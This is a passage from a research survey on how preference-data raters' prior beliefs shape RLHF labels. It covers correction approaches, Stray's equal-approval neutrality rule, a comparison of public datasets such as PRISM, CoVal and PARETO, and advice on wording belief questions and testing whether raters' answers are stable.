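Even a perfect test for motivated reasoning would not show a developer which label is right. The rational-updating objection is a defense of the rater's reasoning, but a reward model is trained only on the label, and an honest mistake affects it in the same way as a dishonest one. What counts as an error in the dataset therefore depends less on how the rater reasoned than on whether the prompt concerns a settled fact, an open empirical question or a question of values.

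On settled facts, labels should match the truth. If the claim in the earlier example is true, the rater who was 90% sure produced a correct label and the rater who was 20% sure produced a wrong one, even though both reasoned well. The belief effect comes entirely from one group being right. Some corrections involve predicting the label of a neutral rater, a hypothetical person with no lean on the issue. This is the wrong target in these cases, because a person with no lean on whether the Earth orbits the Sun is badly informed, and moving labels toward that person's choices would make a correct dataset worse. Developers can instead check the responses against reliable sources. Raters' beliefs are still useful for finding pairs where a shared misconception may have determined the result.

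Raters can't check a response to an open empirical question against an agreed answer. For example, economists who know the evidence still disagree about some effects of the minimum wage. Raters can still judge whether the response treats the evidence fairly. A good response describes the findings on each side accurately and is no more confident than they justify. A fair rater applies the same tests to a response whichever side it favors.

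One way to check for fairness is to keep the reasoning and change the conclusion. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports a study that did almost this. The researchers arranged essentially the same sentences in different orders to make inconsistent arguments for left-leaning and right-leaning conclusions. Participants on each side rated the version that matched their politics higher. A participant could reasonably have found one conclusion more likely, but that would not make the same muddled reasoning any better. If a developer has asked raters to pick the better-argued response, this part of the belief effect is an error.

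A neutral rater is a more sensible target on open questions, if neutral means undecided after looking at the evidence. Some raters are confident because they have studied the subject, and a correction that treated their confidence as a lean would discard the best information in the dataset. Care may also be most needed on open questions, because *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that more complex topics produced more motivated reasoning, and questions that remain open after years of research tend to be complex.

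Many prompts mix the three kinds of question. "Should we keep the death penalty?" raises the open question of whether it deters murder, settled factual questions about how states have used it, and the moral question of whether a government should kill anyone. A developer would have to classify the claims on which the two responses differ, because classifying by topic would be too coarse.

Sorting claims into settled and open will also be controversial. One of Thaler's political topics was whether scientists agree about climate change, and people who reject the consensus would call that question open. If raters voted on the categories, their votes would reflect the same beliefs that the developer was trying to account for. It is better for the developer to sort claims based on the evidence, publish the list of claims it treats as settled, and revise the list when the evidence changes.

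### The pluralist case against correction

On value questions, a belief effect may not be an error. Suppose a prompt asks whether doctors should be allowed to help a terminally ill patient die, and the first response leans toward yes and the second toward no. A rater who believes that people should control their own deaths prefers the first, and a rater who believes that life is sacred prefers the second. Each rater's belief is a view about what makes an answer good, whereas on a factual question a belief can keep a rater from seeing which response is better. If an analyst subtracts the effect of these beliefs, the remaining preference may be a judgment of grammar and tone.

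Pluralists about AI alignment hold that developers should balance competing values and groups instead of looking for one perfect answer. On this view, neutral raters are a questionable standard for correcting other people's labels. People with no view on assisted dying, for example, are a minority with characteristics of their own. Many will never have sat with a dying relative, or had a disability that made them fear what a change in the law might mean. Correcting everyone's labels toward theirs would give the most influence to the people with the least at stake and present the result as unbiased.

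Correcting for raters' beliefs can also erase morally important differences. For example, if an analyst treated the racist and anti-racist beliefs in Sap and colleagues' study of toxicity ratings as equal and opposite biases, the correction would move the labels toward a midpoint between them. That midpoint is a moral position that few people on either side would accept, and the analyst would have chosen it without having to argue for it.

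Another objection concerns consent. If a company asks people what they prefer and then replaces their answers with an estimate of what they would have said without their convictions, it is no longer recording their preferences, though it may still describe the assistant as trained on human feedback. A pluralist would rather recruit raters from all the groups the assistant will serve, keep their disagreements visible in the data, and let the assistant explain several positions or adapt to the person using it.

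This is a strong argument against adjusting labels on value questions toward what a neutral rater would choose. It gives much less support to leaving the usual process alone, since training can turn a modest majority in the rater pool into an assistant that nearly always takes one side. A pluralist should object to that outcome as much as to correction. Recruiting a balanced pool or keeping disagreements visible also requires knowing what raters believe, so the argument supports recording beliefs even where it opposes correcting for them.

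A rater's judgment about a value question can be an error. A rater who opposes abortion may prefer a response that argues against it, but would be wrong to call an accurate account of the opposing view inaccurate.

### Equal approval from each side

Developers still need a way to choose between answers to value questions. Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on every side. A developer would survey each side about several candidate answers and choose the one with the highest approval rate shared by all sides. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

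Stray rejects some simpler rules. An AI trained never to change anyone's opinion would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. Accuracy isn't enough either, because an answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

Suppose 85% of supporters and 45% of opponents approve of one answer to a question about assisted dying, and 65% of each group approve of another. If three-quarters of the raters are supporters, the first answer wins overall by 75% to 65%. If only a quarter are supporters, the second wins by 65% to 55%. Under Stray's rule, the second answer wins in both pools, so the result no longer depends on whom the data vendor recruited.

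The rule is harder to apply when no answer has both high and equal approval. If 80% of one side and 60% of the other approve of one answer, while 50% of each side approve of a second, strictly requiring equal approval selects the second, although both sides like it less. A developer could instead choose the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it less, which would be the first. That seems more sensible, but it gives up the equality that was supposed to make the answer neutral.

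Either version gives each side some power to veto an answer. People who call any answer unfair unless it agrees with them will pull the chosen answer toward their position, and activists could do this deliberately. Someone also has to decide what the sides are. A debate about immigration has more than two, and a small group's view may deserve a hearing but not the same weight as the others. Even sincere approval depends partly on belief, as in the experiments where people considered chatbots unbiased when the chatbots validated them.

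The rule fails on settled facts for the same reason the neutral rater does. An answer would have to treat a well-tested vaccine's safety as doubtful to get equal approval from people who accept that it is safe and people who reject this. Stray offers the rule as a default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge, and says that better facts and arguments should persuade people. The rule is therefore limited mostly to value questions and to open questions on which informed people disagree.

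Ordinary preference labels are not enough to apply it even there, because they record only which of two responses is better. A developer would need to know which side each rater is on and ask whether a response represents that side fairly.

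## What existing preference datasets record about raters

Some public preference datasets contain no information about the raters. Others link each label to a profile with the rater's age, religion or politics. A few studies also asked people for their views on an issue before showing them an AI's writing about it.

The table compares the main datasets. Anthropic's hh-rlhf contains the conversations that the company's researchers searched for causes of sycophancy. OpenAI never released the labels it used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but it published a survey of the raters. DICES contains judgments of whether chatbot conversations are safe, and MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains comparisons of responses to general prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, an attempt to link preferences to detailed profiles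 of the people who hold them. Meta's Community Alignment and OpenAI's Collective Alignment 1 and CoVal also focus on how preferences differ. The last row is PARETO, a set of ratings of AI answers to political questions, from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

A dash means that the published descriptions don't include that information. The final column covers only politics, values and opinions, because timing matters less for facts such as age.

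| Dataset | Rater identifiers | Demographics | Politics | Stated values | Position on the issue | Raters per prompt | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | – |
| InstructGPT survey | – | Group totals | – | – | – | – | – |
| PRISM | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | 1 | Before judging |
| DICES | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | About 70 or 120 | – |
| MultiPref | Yes | – | – | – | – | 4 | – |
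| Community Alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | – |
| Collective Alignment 1 and CoVal | Yes | Yes | – | Criteria for a good answer | – | About 17 | After judging |
| PARETO | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | About 150 | Before judging |

### Datasets with little about raters

A preference label in hh-rlhf is just a pair of conversations, with one marked as chosen. Kirk and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not release rater identifiers, so an analyst can't tell whether two labels came from the same person. Studying raters' beliefs with this dataset means guessing them from the conversations, as Anthropic's researchers did using GPT-4.

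For InstructGPT, 19 raters answered a voluntary survey about their gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. The survey was anonymous, so even OpenAI could not match an answer to a label. About 13,500 volunteers built the OpenAssistant Conversations dataset, but only 270 people answered its optional survey. Researchers can use surveys like these to show that a pool of raters is unusual, but not to explain any particular label.

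MultiPref identifies 227 raters by code, and four of them judged each pair of responses. The codes let an analyst look for patterns in one rater's choices, and researchers have used MultiPref to test a correction for bias. But if a rater picks the response in favour of nuclear power nine times out of ten, an analyst can't tell from the codes alone whether the rater already favoured nuclear power or those nine responses were better.

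DICES has far more raters for each item. In one part, about 70 people from the United States and India judged each conversation. In the other, each conversation was judged by about 120 Americans from a sample balanced by gender, ethnicity and age. That many raters is enough to show that groups disagree about a single conversation, which few preference datasets can do. However, raters judged the safety of one conversation at a time and did not choose between responses, so a difference between two groups could just mean that one group is more lenient.

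### PRISM's profiles

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and surveyed them before they talked to any model. Participants gave their demographics, including religion, and rated how important qualities such as factuality are in an AI. They also wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should behave, and another two to five on their own values and "core beliefs".

Each participant was then asked to hold six conversations: two about something controversial in their community or country, two about something related to their values, and two about anything they liked. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. PRISM contains 68,371 scored responses from 21 models.

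People answered the question about core beliefs in general terms. Common themes were honesty, hard work and empathy, but two people who value all three can still disagree about abortion. The opening messages often don't reveal a participant's views either. Kirk and colleagues note that participants asked what a model thought of abortion more often than they stated their own view.

After each conversation, participants scored how much various qualities had mattered when they chose the best reply. Matching their values or cultural perspective averaged 67 out of 100, compared with 79 for being factual and informative. This is weak evidence that beliefs mattered less than facts, since someone who found a reply more factual because they agreed with it would have scored factuality as the reason for their choice.

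PRISM has no question about politics. Kirk and colleagues let people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words because no fixed list would suit every country. They may have left out a political question for the same reason, since "liberal" means different things in the United States and Australia.

The larger obstacle is that participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two people judged the same replies. If religious participants gave lower scores to replies about abortion, they might have disliked the stance of those replies, or they might have asked different questions and received worse answers. PRISM is well suited to studying how preferences vary between people and countries, but it can't show how much a belief changed someone's choice between two given replies.

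Researchers or developers who can still reach a dataset's raters could ask them what they believe. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, re-recruited 530 of the original 1,500 participants after two years and linked their new judgments to their old profiles. But raters asked about their beliefs this way would be answering after they had labeled the data, and some would have changed their minds by then, perhaps because of what they read while labeling.

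### Community Alignment's political field

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a much larger dataset. Its 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, under instructions to judge by their own opinion. The dataset records each rater's political affiliation as one of seven values.

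Zhang and colleagues also addressed a problem that recording every rater's beliefs would not solve. A belief can affect a choice only if the responses differ in a way relevant to that belief. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned toward traditional values, such as religious belief, and only 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. When they told a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method to build Community Alignment.

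An analyst could use the dataset's political field to study whether conservatives and liberals want different things from an assistant. For example, they might differ on whether a reply to a grieving user should offer the comfort of faith or talk about giving grief time. But Stray and colleagues report that the dataset has no political prompts, so the analyst couldn't study how raters choose between opposing answers about gun control.

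The overlap between raters is also of limited use when only ten people rate each prompt. That is enough to estimate an average effect across thousands of prompts, but not to find the particular prompts where beliefs decided the result. If the ten raters split evenly into believers and non-believers, the difference between the two groups' shares has a standard error of up to 32 percentage points, almost as large as the 40-point belief effect in the earlier example. With 120 raters, as in part of DICES, the maximum falls to 9 points.

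### CoVal's criteria

OpenAI released *CoVal* in January 2026 to show why people prefer one response to another (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It uses the prompts from the company's earlier collective alignment study, which concern subjects where people's values matter, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. A model generated different points of view on the ideal answer and then wrote responses to fit them, so the responses to a prompt are more likely to take different sides.

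About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. After each ranking, they rated six criteria that a response might meet, each on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained.

The criteria are closer to a rater's reasons than anything in PRISM or Community Alignment, but they are not prior beliefs. On basic income, raters on average wanted the response to take seriously the possibility that people would work less. An opponent of basic income might want this, but so might a supporter who thinks a good answer should address the main objection. Raters also saw the criteria only after reading and ranking four responses, so some may have been justifying their rankings.

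Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses by turning the ratings into a score for each response. People preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores pool everyone's ratings, so they can predict the popular choice but not how one rater will differ from the rest. Collective Alignment 1 and CoVal are useful for identifying which value questions divide people and what people want from an answer, but they don't show which side of a question each person was on.

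### Studies that asked for opinions first

PARETO does show this. Stray and colleagues collected it to test a version of the equal-approval rule on 20 American political issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts and generated eight responses to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side of the issue and one that gave a paragraph to each side.

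Each of the 7,434 participants received four issues. For each issue, they first stated their own position, for example on whether abortion should be legal. They then read one randomly chosen response without knowing which model had written it. Finally, they rated how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

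| GPT 5.4's response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argued the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argued the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gave both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People on each side rated a response that argued for their own position 0.27 higher than one that argued against it, slightly more than one step on the five-point scale. Participants read randomly assigned responses, so the gap does not come from different people seeing different material. It is better evidence that beliefs affect ratings than the ratings in Hall's essay, because the researchers, not the participants, decided which side a response took. Unlike Hall's respondents, participants preferred their own side's response to the balanced one. On average, they also rated it at least as fair as the balanced one, which supports the suspicion that people tend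 to call an answer unslanted when they agree with it.

PARETO also shows why recording political affiliation is a poor substitute for asking about the issue itself. Participants' positions on labor unions and the death penalty were largely unrelated to whether they were generally liberal or conservative.

But PARETO doesn't contain preference labels. No participant saw two responses to the same prompt, so the data can't show how many would have chosen the response on their own side. Only about 19 people across both sides rated each response. Stray and colleagues also chose issues that depend on values, such as support for a carbon tax, and avoided factual disputes such as whether the climate is changing, so much of the 0.27 gap may be legitimate disagreement under the standards for judging error.

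Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements a group might agree on, comes closer in one respect, because its training data includes raters' written opinions on the topic. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the experiment, in which groups of four or five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement on the topic from 1 to 7 and wrote down their opinion. The system used these opinions to draft group statements, which the participants then rated. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants also ranked the drafts, and the developers used the rankings to train a reward model. The model uses a person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft.

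The data are public. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) lists their licence as CC-BY-4.0, which allows reuse with credit. The same paper uses surveys on abortion and chatbot personalisation in which people wrote their opinions before rating AI-generated statements.

The public Habermas Machine dataset records raters' prior opinions along with candidate texts and rankings, and its developers trained a reward model on all three. But none of the datasets discussed here combines a choice between two assistant responses to a user's prompt with the rater's earlier belief about a factual claim on which the responses disagree. A belief effect would also be easiest to see between texts that argue for opposite sides, which the Habermas Machine's drafts seldom do because they are meant to win over the whole group. Smaller academic datasets or companies' private ones may include both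 the choice and the earlier belief.

### Reusing prompts and responses

Developers can start with PARETO to study whether people rate political answers lower when they disagree with them, and can use Community Alignment to study whether political affiliation predicts everyday preferences. Neither dataset would let a developer correct its own labels, because the developer's raters are different people who judged different responses.

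If new labels are necessary, the developer can still reuse PARETO's prompts and responses. PARETO includes a response for each side of all 200 prompts, both written by the same model under the same instructions. New raters could state their position on an issue and then compare the two responses side by side. With 50 raters per pair, this would take 10,000 labels and cost at least $10,000, at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label. The new labels would provide the direct comparison that PARETO lacks, though only for American policy questions.

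Factual disputes take more work. The 121 COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used would be a reasonable start, since experts have already checked them. The developer would have to write matched responses that assert and deny each claim, and ask raters whether they believe the claim before showing them the responses.

Prior positions can also be useful to researchers who didn't collect them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* reuses the Habermas Machine data to study whether vague statements win over opponents. Because participants had recorded their positions, the researchers could limit the analysis to groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent.

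### Documentation standards

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for describing a dataset, and a developer might expect one of them to cover raters' beliefs. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of language. A data statement should give the demographics of the people who wrote the text and of those who labelled it. Kirk and colleagues published one for PRISM that covers the participants' backgrounds, the languages they used, their pay and the dates of collection, and also describes the researchers.

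"Datasheets for Datasets", by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions about how a dataset was made and how people should use it. One question is whether the data reveal sensitive information, such as religious beliefs or political opinions. The list therefore presents a record of someone's beliefs as a risk to disclose, and has no question about whether such a record is missing.

CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, comes closest to recording raters' beliefs. It is specifically about the people who label data, and it includes questions for dataset developers about which parts of a task are subjective and whether raters' social backgrounds may have affected their labels. A developer could answer that the task was subjective and that the raters were mostly young men. None of the three forms includes a question about what individual raters believed about the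 claims they judged.

Some researchers already record more about raters than the forms require. *Who and What?* (2026) lists the rater characteristics in four datasets of the kind used to study disagreement between raters. One includes political ideology, another includes political affiliation, and a third includes scores for moral foundations, which measure how much weight a person gives to concerns such as fairness and loyalty. These are general traits, not beliefs about particular claims. To document a dataset that does include beliefs, the existing forms would need fields for the exact question and for whether raters answered it before or after they saw the responses.

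## What to ask raters

Developers can ask about prior beliefs at different levels of detail. Suppose response A says that a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment and response B says that it would not. The most specific option is to ask raters how likely they think it is that a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment. The least specific is to ask only for their age and gender, which leaves an analyst to guess their beliefs from those two facts.

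| Question | Example | What it can miss | How often raters answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim | How likely is it that a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment? | Whether the rater thinks job losses would matter | Once per claim |
| Attitude on the topic | Should the government raise the minimum wage? | Supporters who expect job losses | Once per topic |
| Attitude scale | Several statements about inequality between groups | Views that don't follow from the general attitude | Once |
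| Ideology | One answer from very liberal to very conservative | Differences between kinds of conservative or liberal | Once |
| Party | Democrat, Republican or Independent | Disagreement within a party | Once |
| Demographics | Age, gender, education | Most differences in belief | Once |

The general questions take less work because raters answer them once and an analyst can use the answers for every prompt. The specific questions take more work but come closer to the belief that could have influenced the label. None of the studies below tests all six on the same preference labels, so the evidence for each comes from narrower comparisons.

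### The claim and the topic

A probability suits factual disputes because it shows how sure a rater was as well as which side they were on. An analyst can then work out what an honest rater with that belief would have chosen. An attitude on the topic combines expectations with values. Someone may expect a higher minimum wage to eliminate some jobs and still support it because most low-paid workers would earn more. Their support for the policy suggests they would prefer response B, but their belief about employment suggests they would prefer A. On a question such as assisted dying, there is no fact to assign a probability to, so the developer should ask for an attitude.

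In the COVID-19 debates, a participant's first answer about the specific claim predicted the result much better than the broad label "mainstream" or "skeptical".

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa analysed four datasets of harmful-language ratings. Their regression included rater characteristics, features of the text and combinations of these, and it pushed weak or uncertain effects toward zero, leaving only the clearest. They drew three samples from one of the datasets, a collection of social media comments. Only two rater characteristics had a clear effect of their own in all three samples: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment being rated, and whether they thought it should be removed.

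This seems to favour specific questions, but both answers are opinions about the comment itself. A rater who calls a comment toxic will usually want it removed too, so the second answer nearly repeats the first. A prior belief about a claim is less closely related to the label and will probably predict it less well.

Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* by using what people had written elsewhere. They trained a model to predict how individual Reddit users would judge someone's behaviour in a personal conflict, and gave it different samples of each user's other comments. They scored the predictions from 0 to 100 using macro F1, which gives both possible verdicts equal weight. The score was 56.0 with no comments, 57.4 with comments that expressed attitudes, 58.6 with comments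 that disclosed demographics, and 62.6 with the five comments most similar to the conflict, whatever kind of information they contained.

Demographics did slightly better than attitudes here, which counts against the idea that any attitude is more useful than a demographic fact. But the researchers sorted comments by matching phrases, so "I think that's a good plan" would count as an attitude. Their demographic category also included statements about things like being an omnivore. Relevance to the case mattered more than the type of information, and this clearer result supports asking raters about the claim at issue.

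### Attitude scales

An attitude scale combines answers to several questions about one attitude, so a careless or unusual answer to one question matters less. Researchers validate a scale by checking that its questions measure the same thing and that its scores relate to other attitudes and behaviour as expected.

*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) used three validated scales to measure raters' attitudes. One measured right-wing authoritarianism, which includes attachment to tradition. Another measured social dominance orientation, or support for hierarchies between groups. The third measured hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminism has unfairly disadvantaged men. The 43 raters, recruited in the UK, relabeled 1,600 social media texts as sexist or misogynistic, or not, with up to 23 raters per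 text.

Raters high in authoritarianism were more likely to label a text sexist than those with moderate scores, while raters high in social dominance or neosexism were less likely to do so. If a moderate rater had a 50% chance of calling a text sexist, the estimated chance would be about 93% for a rater high in authoritarianism, 15% for one high in social dominance and 18% for one high in neosexism (log-odds differences of +2.61, −1.71 and −1.54). Gender had no significant effect after a correction for multiple tests.

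Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarianism goes with a protective, traditional view of women, which might make crude remarks about them seem more offensive. Social dominance and neosexism go with open hostility toward women, which might make the same remarks seem acceptable. Both authoritarianism and social dominance are usually associated with the political right, so a single left-right question would group together raters with opposite tendencies. The fitted model gives someone high in both authoritarianism and social dominance about a 71% chance of calling the text sexist, because the two effects partly cancel.

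The directions of the effects are more believable than their sizes. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval for authoritarianism ranges from roughly doubling the odds of a "sexist" label to multiplying them by 90. Raters with very high authoritarianism did not differ significantly from those with moderate authoritarianism, which is odd if the attitude has a steady effect. Agreement between raters was also barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02.

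Describing a rater's attitudes to a language model only sometimes helped it predict that rater's labels. When Jiang and colleagues trained models for this task, adding a short description of each rater's demographics and attitudes raised the best model's score from 63.8 to 65.8 out of 100 but lowered another's from 50.3 to 43.4.

Other studies have found that general values predict some labels. *Whose Values?* (2025) reports that for 8 of 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a social media post. In *Who and What?*, the moral value of care (concern for protecting vulnerable people) was the only rater characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both halves of a large international dataset.

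Scales are therefore worth considering when a whole project concerns one theme, such as sexism. They make less sense for a general preference dataset, where a developer would need a different scale for each subject and most raters would answer many questions unrelated to the prompts they saw.

### Ideology, party and demographics

A single question about ideology takes a few seconds, and researchers can compare the answers with those in many other surveys. But researchers who ask only this question can miss differences that depend on something else about the rater. In one dataset in *Who and What?*, ideology alone had no clear effect on hate speech ratings, but it did when combined with age. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

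Party is an even coarser measure. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) studied offensiveness labels for 2,338 comments on US cable news videos. If party explained the labels well, members of a party would agree with one another much more than with everyone else. Democrats' agreement was 0.176 with one another and 0.148 with other raters. Republicans agreed slightly less with one another (0.139) than with other raters (0.154), though neither figure differed significantly from what randomly formed groups would produce.

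Dividing the parties by gender did not give consistent results either. Democratic men agreed with one another more than Democratic women did in this dataset, but less in a second dataset of toxicity ratings. Pandita and colleagues also had raters predict other parties' answers, which differs from recording the raters' own beliefs. Rating offensiveness is not the same as agreeing with a political claim, and a rater's party would probably be more informative for a prompt about that party's flagship policy. Even then, asking about the policy itself would take about as long as asking about party and would leave less guesswork about what the rater believes.

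Demographics are the easiest information to get, because a data vendor may already have them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much demographics help predict individual raters' ratings. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an arbitrary ID number for that person.

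When the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, adding their demographics improved its predictions a little, and adding their ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID numbers alone. When the researchers tested the model on new raters, adding demographics to the text hardly improved its predictions.

The small improvement for familiar raters came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, for example, her demographics identify her, and the model can learn her personal rating habits. Demographics gave no consistent benefit for raters who shared their profile with others. The model had learned how certain people rate, but very little about how age or education affects ratings in general.

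*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named for the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. On average, women may rate a gendered slur as more offensive than men do, and a developer who wants to know how an assistant's answers affect women should recruit enough women. But the average does not show what a particular woman thinks about the slur, let alone about an unrelated issue such as the minimum wage.

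### Wording a belief question

A question about a factual claim should address the point on which the responses disagree. "Is the minimum wage bad for jobs?" could refer to any minimum wage over any period, so two raters who agree about the evidence might answer differently. "How likely is it that a $15 US minimum wage would reduce total employment within two years?" is less ambiguous. The wording should also avoid evidence and loaded terms, because either may change the belief the question is meant to measure.

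A scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) works well for factual claims. A true-or-false question would record the same answer from a rater who is 55% sure a claim is true and one who is 95% sure, but opposite answers from raters at 45% and 55%, who hardly disagree. If a slider takes too long, five or seven labelled options still record some of the variation in confidence. For value questions, the options can run from strongly disagree to strongly agree.

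Some people agree with almost any statement. To detect this, a developer can ask half the raters about the claim and half about its opposite, subtract the second group's answers from 100, and compare the two groups. Survey researchers have also found that equivalent wordings can lead people to make different choices, such as describing a treatment as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

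The question also needs a "don't know" option that is separate from the midpoint. A rater who has read the research and finds it evenly balanced might answer 50, and so might one who has never thought about it. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, the distribution of survey answers can change dramatically when "don't know" is available. However, some raters will choose it to save time or to keep an opinion private. If a large share of raters answer "don't know", a developer can ask them which way they lean and store those answers separately, so that guesses aren't mistaken for firm beliefs.

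Raters with no prior belief are still useful because their labels show how such people respond to the same pair of responses. However, these raters may be easier to persuade than a neutral rater who has looked at the evidence.

### Absent and unstable opinions

Even a well-worded question can't measure an opinion that a rater doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of missing opinions in raters' existing judgments. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where a rater scored the same prompt and response at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100.

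The researchers classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real preference and answered because the task required it. They classified another 14 as preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot. For example, one rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The rater may have been thinking about the answer's balance the first time and its evasiveness the second. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of what each rater was doing.

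In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, wording affected the ratings. When two prompts had the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so their errors did not cancel out. This is why removing the least consistent raters flipped so many majority verdicts (18.6%). The new verdicts were not necessarily better, because selecting for consistency may also select for severity. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 will look consistent because there is little room for the ratings to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least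 consistent raters or giving them less weight would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by screening for a certain type of rater and has to test the answers instead.

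Answers about prior beliefs have the same problem. In the earlier example, 80% of believers and 40% of non-believers preferred response A. Suppose the two groups are the same size and one person in ten in each group gives the wrong answer about their belief. Then 76% of recorded believers and 44% of recorded non-believers would prefer A, so the gap would shrink from 40 points to 32. If one in five answered wrongly, it would shrink to 24. An analyst who trusted unstable answers could conclude that beliefs matter much less than they do.

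Ghafouri and colleagues describe four tests that a developer can adapt:

- Repeat the question to the same rater on another day.
- Ask it again in different words with the same meaning.
- Change the order of the questions or options.
- Ask about a related claim and check whether the answers fit together.

Checking every answer by asking again would be expensive, but checking a small random sample is enough to estimate how reliable a question is. A rater may also change an answer because they learned something in between, perhaps from the responses, so some of the repeats should come before any labeling on that topic. If a question is unreliable, the developer should rewrite it. If it works for most people but one rater's answers vary widely, the developer can mark that rater's belief as uncertain and keep the labels, since excluding the rater could change the balance of opinion in the pool.

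### What raters think the AI can do

Raters also have beliefs about the AI itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly. A rater who overestimates the car's driving ability may prefer the short road, and training on that label could lead a car that drives less well to go off the cliff.

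Their preference model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model:

ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = α [ V(A) − V(B) ]

Here V measures how good the actions in a clip are compared with what the AI would do on average, assuming the AI behaves as the rater expects. α measures how reliably the rater chooses the option with the higher V. Two raters with the same goals can therefore make different choices if they expect different behavior from the AI.

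Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a rater's beliefs can harm training. A rater's estimate of an action's long-run value may differ by δ from the estimate that would lead to the best training result. If so, the trained system's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ. The proof assumes that raters apply their beliefs without error and that the trained system follows every preference, so the limit may not hold for a language model.

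Realistic beliefs are usually the best ones for raters to have. In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with a goal and some cliffs, and sometimes moved at random. When half its moves were random, labels from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who expected no random moves. But when only 10% were random, labels from the rater who expected none led to the higher average return, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

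To test whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned 259 participants to watch a video of a simulated car driving safely, a video of it crashing, or no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal. Those who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who saw the safe drive (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

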